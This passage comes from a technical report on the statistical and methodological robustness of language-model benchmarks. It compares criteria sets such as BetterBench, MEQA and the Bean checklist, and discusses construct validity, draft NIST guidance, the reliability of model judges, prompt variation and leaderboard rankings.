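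With the same judge and pass rates near 60%, prediction-powered inference gives each model's score a standard error of 2.8 points. The 95% interval for the difference between the two models is then about plus or minus 8 points, or somewhat narrower if the same questions tend to be hard for both. A true gap of 5 points would usually go undetected. Using the judge's marks alone would give a much narrower interval, but it could be centred on the wrong value.

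Adding human marks would reduce the standard error far more than adding questions. Doubling the number of questions to 2,000 lowers it from 2.8 to 2.7 points, while doubling the number of human marks to 400 per model lowers it to 2.1.

Reliable subscores require even more human marks. If 300 of the 1,000 questions are culturally sensitive, a random sample of 200 will include about 60 of them, and each model's score on those questions will have a standard error of about 5 points. An evaluator who cares mainly about culturally sensitive questions should select more of them for human marking and correct the scores for those questions and the rest separately.

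## What a benchmark must do and report to count as robust

Readers can judge a score only if the evaluator reports how it was produced. Since 2024, researchers have published several sets of criteria for benchmarks, and government bodies have begun to draft guidance. The criteria mostly agree about prompt wording and graders, but they differ in how much they require and contain little about culture.

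### Three sets of criteria

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with policymakers, developers and researchers. A benchmark gets 15 points if it fully meets a criterion, 10 if it partly meets it, 5 if its developers only acknowledge the issue and 0 if they ignore it. An average of 10 counts as reasonably good. *MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues, 2025) scores question-and-answer benchmarks from 1 to 5 on 44 items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist without scores, based on a review of 445 benchmarks by 29 experts.

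| | Wording | Graders | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterBench, full marks | Several versions of each input with the same meaning, and a description of how many and how developers made them | Automatic grading, with a description of how developers validated it and the results | A statement of the cultural context and values behind any property that varies between cultures |
| MEQA, high marks | 50 or more varied prompts per task | Kappa above 0.75 between graders, and regular checks of model judges against experts | Nothing |
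| Bean and colleagues | Items that test known weaknesses, such as sensitivity to rewording | Checks on software that reads answers, and the demographics of human raters | Only through the choice of raters |

BetterBench sets no minimum number of versions, so two well-described paraphrases could be enough for full marks. For grading, it gives 10 points to a benchmark with an unvalidated automatic grader and 0 to one that relies entirely on people, because human grading is expensive and hard to scale. To get full marks, developers must report the results of validating the grader, even if those results are poor.

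MEQA has more numerical thresholds, and some of them fit the evidence badly. The number of prompts a model needs depends on how much its scores vary between them, so fifty is more than enough for some models and too few for others. The kappa threshold also doesn't account for how subjective the task is. The people who graded technical answers for the Judge's Verdict dataset reached a kappa of only 0.56.

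MEQA also gives high marks for a 1-to-10 rating scale and low marks for right-or-wrong grading, on the grounds that a finer scale separates answers better. But Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a finer scale also makes verdicts less stable, so the extra information has to make up for the lost stability.

BetterBench covers culture the most, but it mainly requires disclosure. One of its examples of a well-described use case is an adult chatting in English in Western Europe or North America, so a benchmark could get full marks without covering any other region. It's also unclear whether its rule about cultural values, which uses politeness as an example, would apply to MMLU's questions on American law.

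Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K as an example. They recommend rewording the questions, keeping some private and analysing the models' errors, and they call GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They don't mention its dollars, gallons or American names, although two studies found that many models' scores dropped when those details changed. None of the three sets of criteria explicitly requires separate scores for culturally sensitive questions, or a check that the grader treats different languages alike.

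### A reading test that measures something else

Social scientists call an ability such as reading comprehension a construct, hence the term construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers can't measure a construct directly, as they could a person's height, and have to infer it from test scores.

Suppose a reading test has 200 passages, each with one question, and models must give their answers in JSON, a structured format that software can read. Model X scores 50%. Someone then reads its outputs:

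| Model X's outputs | Number | Right in substance | Marked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Missing bracket or extra text | 80 | 64 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 164 | 100 |

Model X answers 82% of the questions correctly. Model Y answers 70% correctly and always produces valid JSON. The test puts Y 20 points ahead, although X is 12 points better at reading.

Researchers can check for this kind of problem without reading every output. Scores on a valid reading test should rise and fall with scores on other reading tests (convergent validity) and should not mainly follow an unrelated skill, such as writing valid JSON (discriminant validity).

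Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries. In this example, the evaluator could give X the correct answers and ask it only to put them into JSON. If X fails 40% of the time, the format explains most of its low score. This problem could affect many benchmarks, since 21.1% of those in the review required structured output such as JSON for at least some tasks.

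They similarly recommend that if a test requires background knowledge it isn't meant to measure, the evaluator should test that knowledge first and adjust the scores. They don't apply this to culture, but it would work there too. Before using a passage about a baseball game to test reading, an evaluator could check whether the model knows the rules of baseball.

### Official guidance

The main official document is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. There appears to be no final version yet, and the guidance is voluntary. The draft's three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

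A related report, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics. It analyses 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-bench Hard and Global MMLU Lite using generalised linear mixed models, which are regression models that can estimate how hard each item is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. This method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

A third NIST document, the draft NIST AI 200-2, instead sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A company could use the method to test models with its customers' languages and phrasing, but the scores would be hard to compare with anyone else's.

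Singapore's AI safety institute has also published guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), but it does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. For the extra difficulties of testing agents, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other documents.

### How many benchmarks comply

Most benchmarks do not meet the basic statistical requirements. Reuel and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks and found that 14 neither ran the same model more than once nor reported any uncertainty. Only three came with a script that reproduces all the original results. In the larger review by Bean and colleagues, 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity.

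These figures cover benchmarks published up to 2024, and those from the larger review are approximate. In that review, pairs of experts who assessed the same paper agreed with an average kappa of only 0.52.

Raldua Veuthey and colleagues applied their criteria to nine cybersecurity benchmarks, which averaged between 2.7 and 3.6 out of 5. Most did well on reproducibility and badly on prompt robustness and reliability.

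MMLU scored lowest overall in BetterBench, at 5.5 out of 15, while GPQA scored 11.0. These totals are a poor guide to robustness because every criterion has equal weight within its stage. A benchmark with full marks on 13 of the 14 design criteria and zero for input sensitivity would still average 13.9 out of 15 for design.

The most detailed evidence on model judges comes from an audit in the paper by Anand. Searches found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. The audit sampled 320 of them, and 227 of those used a model judge to compare systems. These are the shares of the 227 that reported each detail:

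| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge | 91% |
| Number of items | 70% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 46% |
| Exact version of the judge | 39% |
| Whether the evaluation ran more than once | 20% |
| Control for the order of the answers | 16% |

A language model extracted these details, and a person checked 30 papers without seeing its answers. They agreed closely about repeated runs (kappa 0.89) but less well about whether a paper gave the judge's version, which the person counted more papers as giving. The 20% is probably too high because it includes papers that called the judge twice only to swap the order of the answers being judged.

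In Anand's own calculations, the best use of a fixed budget was always to run each judgement once and spend the rest on more items and judges, so running everything twice isn't necessarily good practice. But an evaluator who never repeats a judgement can't tell how much of the variation is chance. Repeating a small sample would be a sensible compromise.

Each repeat also has to be a newly generated response. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models initially returned saved copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

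A reported interval must include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge. The usual method, which resamples only the items, gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points on a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge and 30 items, the real minimum detectable differences were 0.58 to 1.24 points. A paper can therefore report uncertainty as required and still understate it by more than half.

### One standard prompt or many

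OLMES, a standard the Allen Institute for AI proposed in 2024, specifies the prompt format, the worked examples and the method of reading answers for a set of common benchmarks. If every team follows it, their scores are comparable and anyone can check them. It also prevents developers from choosing the prompt that gives their own model the best score.

The reason to use many prompts is that a repeatable result can still be wrong. Suppose each template shifts each model's score by a standard deviation of 2 points, independently of the other models. With a single standard template, the error in the gap between two models then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (2 × √2). Ten teams that use that template will all get the same error, so their agreement isn't evidence that the result would hold with another prompt. Using the same prompt for every model can also be unfair, since Sclar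 and colleagues found that formats that suit one model often don't suit another.

Under MEQA, a benchmark gets high marks for comparability if it uses standard software and the same prompts for every model, and high marks for prompt robustness if it has 50 or more prompts per task. Evaluators can meet both requirements by standardising a set of prompts instead of a single one. With 20 templates, the error in the gap falls from 2.8 points to about 0.6. If the benchmark's developers assign templates to questions at random, they can publish the assignments so that other teams can repeat the test exactly.

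A single standard prompt is still useful for tasks such as tracking one model during training or checking a published score. But if two models' scores on that prompt are close, the difference is weak evidence that one model is better.

The case for keeping a benchmark's original instructions is stronger for judges. On matched material, Anand needed 18 judges to reach a reliability of 0.8 with a generic scoring guide, but only three with MT-Bench's own prompt, scale and reference answers.

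### Are rankings more trustworthy than scores?

Quanta Magazine reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt argues that their rankings deserve more trust than their scores. In the classic example, researchers built a new ImageNet test set in 2019 by following the original procedure. Models' accuracy fell by more than 10 points, but their ranking barely changed.

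The statistics support part of this argument, because the general difficulty of the items and strictness of the judges cancel out in a comparison between systems. A score that has to stand by itself includes them:

error in a score = error in a comparison + s_i/n_i + s_j/n_j + s_ij/(n_i × n_j)

Here s_i is the variance in difficulty between items, s_j is the variance in strictness between judges, and s_ij is the variance from judges being stricter on some items than others. "Error in a comparison" is the error variance from the earlier reliability formula.

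The ranking changes described in earlier sections support Hardt in some cases but not in others:

| What changed | Effect on scores | Pairs of models that swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in MMLU questions | Average drop of 7.7 points | 2 or 3 of 253 |
| GSM8K problems count only if the model gets every rewording right | Drops of 44 to 71 points | 3 of 28 |
| Prompt for summarising EU documents | Typical range of 14% of the gap between the best and worst models | About 17 of 105 |
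| Questions about Sweden instead of translated MMLU | Not comparable | About 100 of 406 |

The first two changes lowered every model's score a lot but left the ranking almost intact. The third changed scores modestly but swapped about one pair in six, because many of the models had similar scores. In the last row, the test measured different knowledge, and about a quarter of the pairs swapped. Rankings therefore separate strong models from weak ones fairly reliably when a change affects all the models in much the same way. They are much less reliable for the top few places on a leaderboard, where a single judge in Anand's study ordered neighbouring systems little better than chance.

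Reuel and colleagues also argue that most benchmarks can give only a relative signal, because their construct validity is poor. But poor validity can affect rankings too, as in the reading example, where the JSON requirement reversed the order of the two models.

Hardt's research group, Social Foundations of Computation, has found another weakness in benchmarks that combine several tasks. Its software package for checking them, *BenchBench* (2024), comes with a warning that the more diverse such a benchmark is, the more its ranking depends on irrelevant changes, such as adding weak models.

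Suppose, for example, that a leaderboard gives a model one point for each model it beats on each of three tasks. A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on the third, so A leads by 2 points to 1. Two weak models then join. Both finish below A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third. A now has 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points and B has 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so B leads, although neither model's answers have changed. Averaging the task scores instead of counting wins would avoid this particular problem. A benchmark that covers many cultures is likely to be diverse in this sense, so its developers need to be especially careful about how they combine the results.

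A ranking also can't show whether any of the models is good enough. A hospital choosing a model to answer patients' questions needs to know how often the best one is wrong, and for that it needs an accurate score.

### What a report must state

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The ability the score is meant to measure, and the users, countries and languages it covers | Bean and colleagues and Reuel and colleagues both require a definition, and a score can be valid for one claim but not another |
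| Every prompt, how the evaluator chose them, and the spread of scores and ranks across them | MEQA gives low marks for reporting only the best prompt |
| How software read the answers, and how many it couldn't read | On ARC-Challenge, the same outputs scored 14% or 81% depending on the method |
| The judge's exact version, instructions and rating scale, and the order of the answers | Only 39% of the papers in Anand's audit gave the version, and 16% controlled for order |
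| The judge's agreement with people on a sample of each model's answers | BetterBench requires validation, and a judge's error rates can differ between models |
| The number of items, judges and runs, and whether repeated responses could have come from a cache | Only 20% of the audited papers said whether they repeated the evaluation |
| An interval that includes variation between prompts and judges, and the minimum detectable difference | Intervals based only on items can be less than half as wide as they should be |
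| The share of culturally sensitive items, separate scores for them, and whose cultures they cover | MMLU's sensitive questions mostly concern North America and Europe, and current criteria don't require separate scores |
| Who wrote or translated the items, and how the grader performs in each language | One reward model passed 23% of English answers and 67% of their Ukrainian counterparts |
| The models' full outputs and the code that scored them | Other people can then mark the same answers again, but only three of the 24 benchmarks in BetterBench had a script that reproduced all their results |
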